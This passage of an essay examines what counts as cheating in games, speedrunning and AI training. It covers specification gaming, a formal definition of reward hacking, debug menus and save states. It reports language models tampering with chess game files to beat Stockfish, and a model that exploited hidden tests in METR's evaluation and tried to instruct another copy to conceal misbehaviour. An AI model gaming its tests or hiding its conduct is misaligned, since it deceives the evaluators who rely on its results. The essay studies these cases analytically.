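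Hemmingsen's comparison of code to physics is almost literally true here, since the program simulated physics. The agents also found other gaps in the simulation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such stories, reports that hiders pushed ramps into a corner of the yard at the exact angle that forced the ramps through the wall and out of play. In an early version without boundaries, hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely.

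Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of six stages of strategy, which are their main evidence that competition produces complex skills. But in their closing discussion, they list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that a better environment would prevent.

### Who or what is to blame

One view is that an agent cheats if it does what a cheat would do. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* (2018) takes this view of *Q\*bert*, describing the agent's play as "underhanded tricks". Wertz's claim that a person can cheat unintentionally would support this view. It also fits the fact that nobody could fairly list the agent's million points beside the scores of people who played the game as designed.

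But the act alone didn't settle whether human players had cheated, and it doesn't settle the matter here. If a person had found the blinking cubes and entered the score in a contest that allows glitches, as Speed Demos Archive does for speedruns, other players would have admired the discovery. Judging only by the act would also mean that the same network cheated in eight of its 30 test games and played honestly in 22, though it turned pictures into joystick movements by the same fixed rule in all of them. The only difference was how each game happened to start. A better comparison is the runner who didn't cheat but whose time doesn't count because her brother secretly patched her game.

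Another view is that the agent could not have cheated, because it never grasped or accepted a rule. Suits would agree, since his cheat wants to win and chooses to ignore rules she understands. The agreement test from the previous section gives the same answer, because a player fails it only by knowingly taking something that others had not agreed to allow. Dharna and colleagues make the point about *NetHack*, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. Success is so rare that researchers usually train agents on the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters. They "did not know that this behavior was undesirable", as Dharna and colleagues put it, and the *Q\*bert* network had no way of knowing either.

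This seems right, but it also limits how we can praise the agent. According to the BBC's headline, the program had found a way to "beat" *Q\*bert*. If the agent can't cheat because it has no grasp of the rules, then in Suits's sense it can't win either. The excuse covers only the agent. Someone who entered the million points in a human high-score table would be lying, just like a runner who passes off a tool-assisted run as her own playing. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, by contrast, described the bug as a bug and published a video of it.

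That leaves the person who wrote the goal function. In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) blame such behaviour on a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the training algorithm. In their main example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up a block and placing it is difficult, so the agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking anything.

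It is harder to say who is at fault in *Q\*bert*. The designers of the arcade game chose its scoring to entertain paying players, and the bug may have been introduced in the home version. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used the game's score as the agent's goal, as researchers commonly do, and were not disappointed by the result. They list among their contributions that their method could exploit the design of games and even find a bug. In Murphy's case, nobody wrote the goal function, because the program derived it from a recording.

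Krakovna and colleagues offer a reason why the *Q\*bert* result could please its makers. Researchers who use Atari games to compare training algorithms want to know whether an algorithm can reach a high score, with or without a loophole, so they can treat an exploit as a sign of ingenuity. When someone wants the blocks stacked, the same kind of exploit is a failure. The *Q\*bert* network was therefore a success as a test of an algorithm, though an inconsistent one, with 22 poor games out of 30. It would have been a failure for anyone who wanted a program that could play through the levels. The same goes for the boat-racing agent that circled for points and never finished the course.

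They also concede that they have no objective way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones. Their example of a welcome surprise is a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in the board game Go in 2016, which experts took for a mistake until it helped win the game. An observer who knew only that an agent had done something strange and scored well could not tell whether the surprise was welcome without finding out what the agent's builders wanted.

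When a goal function clearly misses what its author wanted, it is often too strong to say that she is at fault. Dharna and colleagues warn against blaming the author because experienced researchers expect loopholes in most goal functions. They recommend distrusting a new one even after long testing. A careful author could easily fail to foresee the flipped block. She is responsible in the sense that she is the one who can repair the goal, and she deserves blame if she knows about the loophole and still presents the score as evidence of skill.

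### A definition that does not mention intention

Arguments about what an agent knew are unnecessary for deciding whether a goal function is safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the problem using only averages. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average total that policy $\pi$ earns on the goal function used in training, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average on the true objective. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

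$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from one policy to another can raise the total reward in training while lowering what the designers care about.

Suppose the makers of a Lantern Hill agent train it on the game's score but care only about whether the courier rings the bell. One policy ignores coins, rings the bell in 9 attempts out of 10 and averages 900 points. Another first collects 50 coins, worth 500 points, but rings the bell in 5 attempts out of 10, for an average of $500 + 0.5 \times 1000 = 1000$. The score is hackable because the second policy scores higher but rings the bell less often, although neither policy uses a glitch or breaks a rule.

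Whether the score is safe depends on which policies are available to the agent. If it can only ignore coins or collect 20 of them, the score is safe, because ignoring coins is better by both measures. The score is still safe if the agent can also stand still, since that is the worst policy by both measures. But the answer may change if the agent can also choose between policies at random, for example by ignoring coins in four attempts out of five and standing still in the fifth.

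| Policy | Average score | Chance of ringing the bell |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores coins | 900 | 0.90 |
| Collects 20 coins first | 800 | 0.60 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores coins four times in five, otherwise stands still | 720 | 0.72 |

Switching from the random policy to the one that collects 20 coins now raises the score from 720 to 800 but lowers the chance of ringing the bell from 0.72 to 0.60. The three original policies rank in the same order by score and by the true objective, but the relative gaps between them differ, so a mixture of those policies can rank differently on the two measures.

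Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond this example. If an agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a goal function is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two is constant and so ranks all policies equally. If the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs of goal function and objective always exist.

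The definition is deliberately strict. A goal counts as hackable if a harmful switch is possible, even if training is unlikely to make one or the harm would be small. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable goal may still be safe in practice if the agent does not pursue it too hard. The *Q\*bert* bug was present in all three long training runs, but only one produced an average score suggesting that its agent had found it.

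The definition also requires someone to state the true objective. If the makers of the *Q\*bert* agent wanted it to complete levels, its score was hackable, because the agent earned nearly a million points while stuck after the first level, and a policy that completed several levels could easily score less. If they wanted only points, the score $J_1$ and the true objective $J_2$ are the same, and changing policy cannot raise one while lowering the other. The choice between ingenuity and failure that Krakovna and colleagues describe is therefore a choice of $J_2$.

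### Language models against a chess engine

The excuse that an agent never understood a rule is much weaker for a language model, which has learned from a great deal of human writing and is given its goal in words. Palisade Research, a Californian group that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, had several such models play chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world and far better than any of the models. Schneier (2025), in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*, reports that the researchers gave each model a text box to reason in before its next move.

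While losing one game, OpenAI's o1-preview reasoned that the researchers had told it to beat a strong opponent, which did not have to mean winning "fairly". *AI tries to cheat at chess when it’s losing*, in Popular Science, reports that some of the models eventually tried to change the game's files in their favour. Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that some also used Stockfish itself, much as a human cheat at chess might consult an engine. Klein reports in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* that some models cheated without prompting, some needed a nudge, and others could not work out how.

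A model that edits the files resembles the memory editor in Lantern Hill, because the game continues from a position that no legal moves produced. One could still argue that the model used only permitted inputs, in the sense that Palisade's interface let it send the commands. A better defence is that the researchers may have allowed any method if they asked for a win without saying that it had to come from chess moves. The opponent was also so strong that the task might reasonably have looked like a puzzle with an unorthodox solution.

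Suits's distinction between goals is a good reply. Anyone can arrange the pieces so that Black has White in checkmate, but winning at chess means getting there by legal moves. A request to win a game therefore includes following its rules, unless the person asking makes clear that they don't apply. The rules of chess are among the best known of any game, and the sentence from o1-preview even distinguishes winning from winning fairly.

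This makes "cheating" a much better description of the unprompted tampering than of anything in *Q\*bert*. I would not rely on that one sentence alone, though, because what a model writes while reasoning may not fully reflect what produced its next command. The models that needed a nudge are even weaker evidence, because a nudge can amount to permission. Dharna and colleagues mostly leave staged tests of misbehaviour out of their collection, preferring surprises that researchers came across while working on something else. A match that a model has almost no chance of winning by fair play shows what it may do under that kind of pressure, but not how often it would tamper with an ordinary game.

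Researchers can test the effect of permission by changing the wording. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) does this for programming tasks that a script marks automatically, using five versions of the instructions:

- One asks the model to exploit the marking whenever it can, because this will help the researchers to find weaknesses.
- Another makes passing the script the only goal and the description of the task merely a guide.
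- A neutral version describes the exploits as things that language models have been observed to do, without approving or condemning them.
- A prohibition calls the exploits undesirable and tells the model to solve the problems normally.
- The harshest version adds that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such exploits.

A model that fools the script after the first instruction is doing as it was asked, but the same program breaks an explicit rule after the prohibition. The harshest version forbids the same things as the plain prohibition and adds a description of any model that disobeys. Only the neutral version leaves the model to infer what the researchers would accept, as a chess player must when someone just asks her to win.

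### Three time horizons for one model

The definition of cheating can also change a measurement. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of software tasks, and they differed by a factor of more than 20.

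METR considers a model to be cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

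METR normally marks attempts in which a model cheats as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours.

The way a tester scores cheating can change the result a model gets from the same set of attempts. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solving three properly, failing three and cheating on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3 out of 10, or 30 percent. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent. If the tester discards the four tasks, the rate is 3 out of 6, or 50 percent. Since the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to half, these tasks are longer than the model's horizon by the first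 method, shorter by the second and equal to it by the third.

Marking cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but it may understate the model's skill, because the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating. Marking it as success measures how well the model can get a pass by any means, which is a real ability but not the one the tasks were meant to test. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. The usual method also gave a wide interval, from 5 to 40 hours.

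METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Based partly on other test results from OpenAI, it believes the model's software skills are not far beyond those of its best rivals, which makes the 270-hour figure doubtful. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Neither METR's definition of cheating nor Skalse's definition of hackability requires intention. Under METR's clause about bugs, the blinking-cubes exploit in *Q\*bert* would count as cheating, but luring enemies off the pyramid would not, because it involved no bug and nobody had disallowed it. This makes sense for a tester, who has to mark an attempt without first settling what the model understood. METR adds that its prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of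 the model.

There is some further evidence about what GPT-5.6 Sol may have understood. METR observed it reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Concealment was good evidence against human players, and it is at least suggestive here. It also makes the measurement less reliable, since METR can mark as failures only the attempts it detects. METR says it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might only have learned to hide it.

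## How exploits differ from debugging tools

The language models that edited the chess game's files changed the position without making a move. Game developers also routinely change a game's state without playing it. A developer testing the bell at the end of Lantern Hill doesn't want to play three levels each time she changes a line of code, so she writes a tool that puts the courier next to the bell. Such tools often stay in the finished game, where players find them.

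### What the tools do to the state

Suppose at some frame the courier is at pixel 40 of level one with three lives. Ordinary play can change these values only a little by the next frame, such as by moving him to pixel 43. A debug menu lists the values and lets the tester pick new ones, so a single press can put him in level three. A console lets the tester change them with typed commands, and many consoles can also switch off rules such as gravity or the wall test. A cheat code usually makes one fixed change. Loading a save state replaces everything in memory at once, including the hidden random number, so a tester can replay the moments before a crash as often as she needs.

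Menus, consoles and codes are part of the program, while save states usually come from an emulator. In the formula $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, choosing "level three" from a menu is an input $a_t$ like any other, and $f$ includes the instructions that carry it out.

Developers leave these tools in for various reasons. Deleting code shortly before release can break something that already works, so it may be safer to disable the button combination that opens a debug menu and leave the menu itself in the game. Some studios keep a console for players who build their own levels, and others keep codes because players enjoy them. Players often can't tell which reason applies. In *Debug Mode TASes*, Evans asked why tool-assisted runs of *Mega Man 3* avoid some time-saving tricks that use the second controller. He remembered someone telling him that the tricks would count as cheat codes. He suspected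 that the developers had used them for testing and then either forgotten to remove them or chosen not to.

### A code and a glitch that both skip a level

*Sonic the Hedgehog* (1991) has a code that lets the player choose a starting level, and glitches that carry Sonic from near the start of some levels to the end. As Hemmingsen points out, speedrunners ban the code but accept the glitches. Yet both let the player skip parts of the game, and both use the program exactly as it shipped.

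The developers' intent explains the difference between exploits and debugging tools in *Sonic*, but not in *Super Mario Bros.* Its designers hid "warp zones" in the game, which are rooms with pipes that lead from the first of its eight worlds to the fourth, and from the fourth to the eighth. The fastest runs use them, although they are deliberate and skip most of the game.

Hemmingsen gives two reasons why the difference between codes and glitches isn't settled by saying that codes are used outside play and glitches inside it. The *Sonic* code fits that description, because players enter it at the title screen, before the timer starts. But first, players enter codes in *Grand Theft Auto IV* during the game, by dialling numbers on the hero's mobile phone, and the leaderboard's rules still forbid them. Second, runners may leave play and come back, as they do when they save and reset *Ocarina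 of Time* to avoid a walk. If that is legal, a *Sonic* runner could start normally, reset the console and then enter the code, and it is hard to say why that should be different.

Skill does not distinguish exploits from debugging tools, although anyone can type a code. Runners accept a glitch in *Ocarina of Time* that makes Link effectively invincible but reject the phone codes that restore health in *Grand Theft Auto IV*, even though both make the game easier. The difficulty of the input can't be what matters either. If Lantern Hill's invulnerability code required forty presses, each on an exact frame, it would still be a code even though it would take months to learn.

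The remaining test is what the rules name. It always gives an answer, but the answer can change even when the game doesn't. According to the SDA Knowledge Base's *Rule history*, Speed Demos Archive used to forbid dying on purpose for an advantage and resetting to save a walk. In September 2005 it began to allow both, with separate categories for them. Rules can also allow codes. A member of the TASVideos forum describes two speedrun categories for the fighting game *Killer Instinct Gold*, one of which uses codes that speed up the fights and remove blocking. The rules set out what a runner may do in a category, but they don't explain why organisers usually treat codes and glitches differently.

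| Technique | Built for this purpose | Used during play | Difficult to do | Usual ruling in open categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-select code in *Sonic* | yes | no | no | banned |
| Health code in *Grand Theft Auto IV* | yes | yes | no | banned |
| Warp zone in *Super Mario Bros.* | yes | yes | no | allowed |
| Level-skipping glitch in *Sonic* | no | yes | varies | allowed |

### Hemmingsen on subversion

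Hemmingsen thinks speedrunning rests on three values, each overriding the one before. The first is skill, which explains the ban on special controllers. The second is the runners' shared knowledge of the game. Runners kept the glitch that jumps to the credits of *Vice City* because it represented their best knowledge, even though it made the run less of a test of skill. But knowing a cheat code is knowledge too, so he needs a third value to explain why codes are banned.

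This third value is subversion, which means playing against the designers' intentions or without regard for them. Skipping a level with a glitch subverts the game, but skipping it with a code does not, because the programmers provided the code. Hemmingsen compares speedrunning to parkour, in which people climb and vault over city structures that architects meant them to walk around. A course built for parkour would miss the spirit of the activity, however hard it was. He accepts the odd consequence that a "glitch" planted by developers for runners to find would arguably be closer to a cheat.

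Warp zones are a problem for this account. Hemmingsen accepts that runners make some moves as the designers intended, such as walking and jumping. He says they exclude codes because the programmers meant codes to undermine the skills of the game, and codes do. But a warp zone also lets the player skip whole worlds of difficult jumps, as its designers intended. He could reply that the player has to reach the warp zone by playing, but that would bring back the distinction between inside and outside play, which he has just rejected.

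The account also requires runners to know what developers intended. If the developers of *Mega Man 3* left the second-controller tricks in as a treat for players, a runner who uses them is following the developers' plan. If the developers forgot to remove the tricks, she is doing something they never meant players to do, which sounds subversive. The same inputs would therefore be banned in the first case and allowed in the second, and she might have to ask a programmer which case applies.

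A built-in code can also help a player exploit a game. One run of *Super Metroid*, listed at 14:52.88, relied on such a code to set up arbitrary code execution, in which a player uses a glitch to make the game carry out the player's own instructions. According to a TASVideos staff member, it was probably the first run the site published that used a code to gain an unfair advantage. The site allowed it because the code served a larger goal and made several parts of the game harder.

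Subversion therefore describes what runners enjoy better than it sorts the hard cases. A simpler reason for banning most codes is that they leave little to compete over. If a code leads straight to the ending, everyone who can press the buttons gets nearly the same time. The warp zones leave several difficult levels to play, and players still have to fight the faster fights in *Killer Instinct Gold*. This reason also has exceptions, because a glitch can leave very little of a race and runners usually keep the category anyway. But it doesn't require guessing what anyone intended.

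### Opening the debug menu in *EarthBound*

*EarthBound*, a role-playing game for the Super Nintendo released in Japan as *Mother 2*, combines an exploit with a debugging tool, which these tests try to separate. Its developers left a debug menu in the program, but no button code for opening it is known. WikiBound's *Check area glitch* describes a glitch as the only known way to open the menu, apart from hacking.

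The glitch comes from the way the game stores its world. The SDA Knowledge Base's *Earthbound/Tricks and Glitches* explains that all the towns and rooms lie on one large map. When the player has Ness, the hero, check the spot in front of him, the game looks up what is there and shows the matching text. At certain spots on the map's outer edge, the game instead reads from an arbitrary place in memory and treats whatever it finds as text. This usually produces a stream of garbage, but it can also freeze the game or, rarely, delete saved games.

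The SDA Knowledge Base's *Earthbound/any %* gives the route for a player with ordinary controllers:

1. Play through the opening night, then buy a Skip Sandwich for $38. It makes Ness walk faster.
2. Go to the cliffs east of his house and squeeze through a gap between two solid tiles.
3. Hold Y or R on the second controller and check the north-east corner of the area. If the player is lucky, the garbage text leads to an empty box.
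4. Press or release any button on the second controller. Exactly 11 or 13 frames later, close the box by pressing down, right, A, B and Y together on the first.
5. The debug menu opens, with its items in gibberish. Choose the one that jumps to an event, and enter 69. The game goes to a scene after the final battle, in which a neighbour's child knocks on Ness's door.

The strange fourth step has an explanation. A player called mugg, who made a tool-assisted run of the game with a partner called pirohiko, reports what pirohiko discovered about it. Four neighbouring bytes of memory must hold the values 0A, 00, 80 and C5, written in hexadecimal, where each digit can take sixteen values. The first byte starts counting down when the second controller sends an input, so the player has to wait until it reaches 0A. The second is always zero. The other two record which buttons the player is pressing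 on the first controller. Pressing A sets the third byte to 128, which is 80 in hexadecimal. In the fourth byte, B counts for 128, Y for 64, down for 4 and right for 1, so

$$128 + 64 + 4 + 1 = 197,$$

which is C5 in hexadecimal.

*EarthBound*'s text contains commands as well as letters, and 0A is the command "go to". The three bytes after it presumably give the address. The game reads its record of the player's button presses as dialogue, and the command in that record sends it to the debug menu.

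Everything up to this point is an exploit carried out with permitted inputs, but the jump to event 69 uses a debugging tool as its developers intended.

### Two sites accept the run

mugg and pirohiko submitted their first run through the menu to TASVideos in 2010. It used another spot on the map's edge, in a circus tent, and had to wait there for about 10,000 frames, nearly three minutes, while the program pressed two buttons alternately. The discussion under mugg's notes was heated.

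Warp, who had called impossible button combinations an abuse of the hardware, said that the site forbade the cheat itself, however a player triggered it. He argued that if a studio disabled a code at the last minute but left its effect in the program, a player who triggered that effect through a glitch would still be cheating. He considered the debug menu the same kind of thing. Limne, another member, saw no real difference between using the menu to reach the ending and corrupting memory to get there directly, which the site already allowed. Acheron86 objected to the word "cheat" because the menu existed for testing. mugg himself admitted that codes were forbidden and wrote that "we bypass this restriction by glitching to the debug menu".

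The judge, FractalFusion, allowed the run because nobody knew how to reach the menu without an external code, so the menu could count as part of the glitch. He added that if anyone later found a built-in code that opened the menu, the run would move to an "impure" category, and the site would probably reject new runs like it.

This condition makes sense for a competition, even though it makes the status of a run depend on a code that its makers did not use. If a simple code opened the menu, the site would be banning the quick way in and rewarding people for using a slower one. While the glitch is the only way in, players are competing to find it and perform it quickly. Warp was right that the jump to the ending is a developer's tool, but his rule would have excluded the part of the run that was hard to discover.

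The first published version took 30 minutes and 42 seconds. According to TASVideos' *Publication History of EarthBound*, the partners cut this to 9 minutes and 2 seconds in 2012, and the next year pirohiko replaced it with a run of just over 4 minutes that used a different glitch.

In 2014 Speed Demos Archive accepted an *Earthbound* run that a player called nemi had performed by hand using the debug menu. Five volunteers explain why in Speed Demos Archive's *Earthbound (Any %) (Single Segment) [Large-skip glitches]*. One timed the run at 9 minutes and 56 seconds, stopping the clock when nemi entered the command that jumps to the end. The volunteers' main worry was that he had lost about half a minute waiting for the glitch to work. Several wrote that they had found no cheating, but none discussed whether using a developers' menu might be cheating, even though the site bans codes that help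 the player.

They seem to have regarded the menu as a reward for a trick that hardly anyone could perform on a real console. Allowing it also mattered less because the site usually separates runs into categories. The SDA Knowledge Base's *Earthbound* page lists one category that excludes the debug menu and another that excludes every glitch, so nobody has to compete against nemi's method.

### How TASVideos rewrote its rule

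TASVideos later turned the *EarthBound* decision into a general rule. Until November 2021, the site banned cheats, debugging codes and any hidden menu that players could open immediately, but allowed the same features when players reached them directly through a glitch. When someone asked about *Castlevania: Aria of Sorrow*, whose debug menu is normally closed but opens if a player corrupts the game's memory, a moderator said this was allowed and pointed to *EarthBound*.

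TASVideos later replaced its rules, and a November 2025 copy of the new ones no longer contains the ban on debugging codes or the exception for glitches. The site allows arbitrary code execution in runs that aim for the fastest completion, and it still bans selecting a later level. A run like *EarthBound*'s doesn't appear to break these rules, but the sentence that expressly permitted it is gone.

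The new TASVideos rules sort codes mainly by their effects. Codes that unlock a harder difficulty or bonus content are acceptable in any run. A code that adds gameplay can have its own branch in the Standard class, which holds the site's conventional records, but a code that changes or disables the game's mechanics can't have one unless it does so by unlocking an item or a skill. Since June 2022, the site has also accepted codes in its Alternative class, which is for runs that people find entertaining.

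The maker of a *Kid Chameleon* run tested what "adds gameplay" means. In the game's second level, a secret combination of inputs sends the player to the final boss. The maker calculated that 52 percent of his video showed play that no run of the full game would contain. A site administrator replied in the TASVideos forum that gameplay is a task or puzzle meant for a human to solve by sending inputs. A code that moves the player ahead adds no such task, and it removes the levels in between. The same administrator wrote "what are you even speedrunning?" to someone who had found a code that led straight to the ending of a music game.

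This is close to the simpler reason for banning most codes, which is that they leave too little to compete over. Judges who use that reason don't have to find out why the developers left a code in, but some cases are still difficult. In *Chip 'n Dale: Rescue Rangers*, pressing A and B on the status screen brings up the prompt "Give up?", and runners use it to lose a life and reappear somewhere useful. The administrator called this a suicide code that adds nothing, so it wouldn't belong in the Standard class. One could just as well call it a menu option available to every player.

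### The debug screen in *Minecraft*

In the Java edition of *Minecraft*, a player can open the debug screen by pressing F3, without using a glitch. The screen shows her exact coordinates, the direction she is facing and a good deal of technical information. The developers leave it open to every player, and it is useful for reporting bugs as well as for navigating.

Speedrunners have long been free to use it in the game's most popular category, in which each run takes place in a new random world. They have to reach a dragon through a portal in an underground stronghold. An item called an eye of ender flies toward the nearest stronghold when thrown, and the debug screen turns this hint into a measurement. Let $x$ be the distance east of the starting point and $z$ the distance south. Suppose an eye thrown at $(0, 0)$ flies exactly south-east, so the stronghold lies on the line $z = x$. A second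 eye, thrown from $(200, 0)$, flies 39.8 degrees east of due south, which gives

$$x = 200 + z \tan 39.8^\circ \approx 200 + 0.833z.$$

Setting $x = z$ puts the stronghold about 1,200 blocks east and 1,200 south. The leaderboard's rules allow runners to enter their readings into a calculator program that does this calculation.

Runners have also found an exploit within the tool. The debug screen can show a pie chart of how the program spends its time, which helps developers see what is slowing it down. Chests and certain other objects take the program a measurable amount of time to process. A runner can therefore locate treasure or a hidden room through solid rock by turning on the spot and watching the slices change. The developers did not intend the chart to be used this way, but this is also legal.

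*Minecraft*'s debug screen provides the same sort of information as a banned RAM-watch, but every copy of the game has the screen and runners have agreed to use it. They don't allow tools that change the game world, so a runner who used the game's typed commands to teleport or give herself items would void her run.

### What the EU court decided about Datel

Some devices change a game's memory without help from its developers. A British company, Datel, sold one called Action Replay for Sony's PSP, a handheld console. In the racing game *MotorStorm: Arctic Edge*, players normally have a limited supply of turbo boost and must earn points before they can choose certain drivers. Datel's software ran alongside the game and removed both restrictions by changing the values of variables in the console's working memory, without changing the game's code.

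Sony sued in Germany for infringement of its copyright in the program, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In October 2024 the court held that the EU's directive on computer programs protects source code and object code, because these allow someone to reproduce the program. The directive does not protect the values a running program keeps in memory, as long as changing them doesn't make it possible to reproduce the program. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Sony's appeal in July 2025.

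In terms of Lantern Hill, the law protects $f$ and not the current contents of $s_t$, so a company that sells a program for changing 3 lives to 99 does not infringe the game's copyright. An adviser to the court, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had compared the customer to someone who turns to the last page of a detective novel to find out who the murderer is. The author can't forbid this, even if it spoils the suspense. Hemmingsen used much the same comparison to explain why runners may ignore a designer's plans.

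The ruling concerns copyright, however, and has no bearing on whether a player is competing fairly. Organisers may ban a device that is lawful to sell, as TASVideos does with Action Replay and the Game Genie in its standard runs. One Game Genie code opens *EarthBound*'s debug menu when the player checks the in-game bank card. According to mugg, pirohiko apparently found the right button presses by studying that code. Using the code itself in the run would have opened the same menu, but TASVideos would have rejected the run.

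### Save states in Go-Explore

A dispute over an agent called Go-Explore raised the same issue for save states. Adrien Ecoffet and his colleagues at Uber AI Labs introduced Go-Explore in 2019 for games in which points are rare. The hardest well-known example was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about an explorer in a pyramid. To earn the first points, the explorer has to use ladders and a rope, then jump over a rolling skull to reach a key. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never reaches the key, so it has almost no successes to learn from.

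Even an agent that has reached a promising room may fail to get back to it. Suppose the way there takes 100 correct inputs, and the agent tries something random 5 percent of the time in the hope of discovering something new. If every such deviation is fatal, it returns with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent. Go-Explore avoids this by separating the return from the exploring. It keeps an archive of places it has visited, with a save state for each, and repeats the following steps:

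1. Choose a place from the archive, favouring those it has rarely visited.
2. Load the save state.
3. Press buttons more or less at random for a short while.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace an old entry if the program has found a better way there.

The basic version shrinks the screen to a tiny grey picture and treats identical pictures as the same place.

This phase produces a long list of inputs that works from one exact starting state. In a second phase, a neural network practises parts of that route, working backwards from near the end, until it can play from the start without loading a saved state. The network averaged more than 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best. When the researchers defined places by the explorer's position, room and keys instead of by tiny pictures, the average rose above 650,000. The best run scored nearly 18 million, against a human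 record of about 1.2 million. An improved version, published in *Nature* in 2021, averaged over 1.7 million with the same kind of help.

Critics objected that the save states were an unfair aid. Rival methods had to start from the beginning after each death, so the scores weren't comparable. A robot that drops a cup can't return to the moment before it fell, so a method that depends on save states might be useless outside a simulator.

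Ecoffet and his colleagues replied that the finished network plays without save states, and they tested it with random interference in its controls. They also pointed out that engineers often train robots in simulators, which can restore earlier states, and saw no reason to give up that advantage during training. Finally, they built a version that never restores a state. It trains a network to return to a chosen place by playing, and explores from there. When places were defined by position, room and keys, this version averaged 97,728 points.

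That last result contradicts the claim that Go-Explore worked only because of save states. Save states may still have made a large difference, though. The version that used them scored more than seventeen times as much with the same kind of help, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

Go-Explore's first phase closely resembles making a tool-assisted run, and its second resembles a speedrunner's months of practicing the tricks by hand. Nobody thinks such a speedrunner cheats when she plays the route live, and the network doesn't cheat either. The critics' complaint about comparison still holds. A reader who sees Go-Explore's 43,000 points beside a rival's 11,000 may conclude that Go-Explore learns better under the same conditions, when only Go-Explore could reload saved states.

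## Control noise as a way to block unintended strategies

Go-Explore's first phase can rely on a fixed list of inputs because an Atari game always responds to the same inputs in the same way. Researchers can remove this predictability by randomly changing some inputs, so that the game sometimes carries out "right" when the agent chooses "jump". They don't have to know in advance what the agent will try. The noise also stops some exploits, but which ones depends on how precise their timing has to be, not on what the game's designers intended.

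### Memorising a game that never varies

Researchers usually train agents on Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment, a software package that connects an agent to an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that the console had no source of randomness. Early versions of the package added none, and every game started in the same state. In the notation for Lantern Hill, $s_0$ and $f$ were both fixed, so the list of inputs $a_0, a_1, a_2, \ldots$ alone determined the score.

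An agent could therefore do well without looking at the screen. In Lantern Hill, it might hold "right" and jump on frames 210, 388 and 530 because those jumps happened to clear the pits and guards the first time. This is an open-loop policy, which sends a fixed list of inputs whatever happens. A closed-loop policy chooses each input from what the agent observes. If a guard started three pixels further left, a closed-loop agent could jump earlier, while the open-loop agent would run into him.

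To find out how far memorising could go, some of these researchers wrote a program called the Brute. It stores every game it has played as a tree of inputs and the screens that followed them. Because the game never varies, trying an input once at a given point shows exactly what it leads to. The Brute replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally presses something at random to look for a better one.

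Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two agents that learn to respond to the screen. One was DQN, the neural network that made Atari games a popular test for AI. The other, Sarsa, used an older learning method with hand-designed features. Each agent played five games for 50 million frames per game, and its score was the average of its last 100 attempts. The Brute easily won at *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* and lost at the other three. In an earlier comparison, which scored the agents differently, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

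So a high score on the old version of the package was poor evidence that an agent could play the games. The Brute used only permitted inputs and the games' own scoring, so nobody would call it a cheat, but it solved a different problem from the one the researchers were interested in.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a kind of noise called sticky actions. On every frame, the game ignores the agent's new input with probability $\varsigma$ (the Greek letter sigma, in the form it takes at the end of a word) and repeats the input it carried out on the frame before. If $a_t$ is the input the agent chooses and $\tilde{a}_t$ the one the game carries out, then

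$$\tilde{a}_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1 - \varsigma, \\ \tilde{a}_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma. \end{cases}$$

The usual value of $\varsigma$ is 0.25. The interference happens only at the input link, so the program itself doesn't change and still computes $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \tilde{a}_t)$.

If an agent switches from "right" to "jump" and keeps choosing "jump", the game will eventually execute the jump. The probability that the game repeats "right" exactly $n$ more times first is $\varsigma^n(1 - \varsigma)$. (The formula printed in the paper swaps $\varsigma$ and $1 - \varsigma$.) With $\varsigma = 0.25$, the jump starts on time in 75 percent of cases, one frame late in about 19 percent and two frames late in about 5 percent. The average delay is a third of a frame, or less than 6 milliseconds at 60 frames a second.

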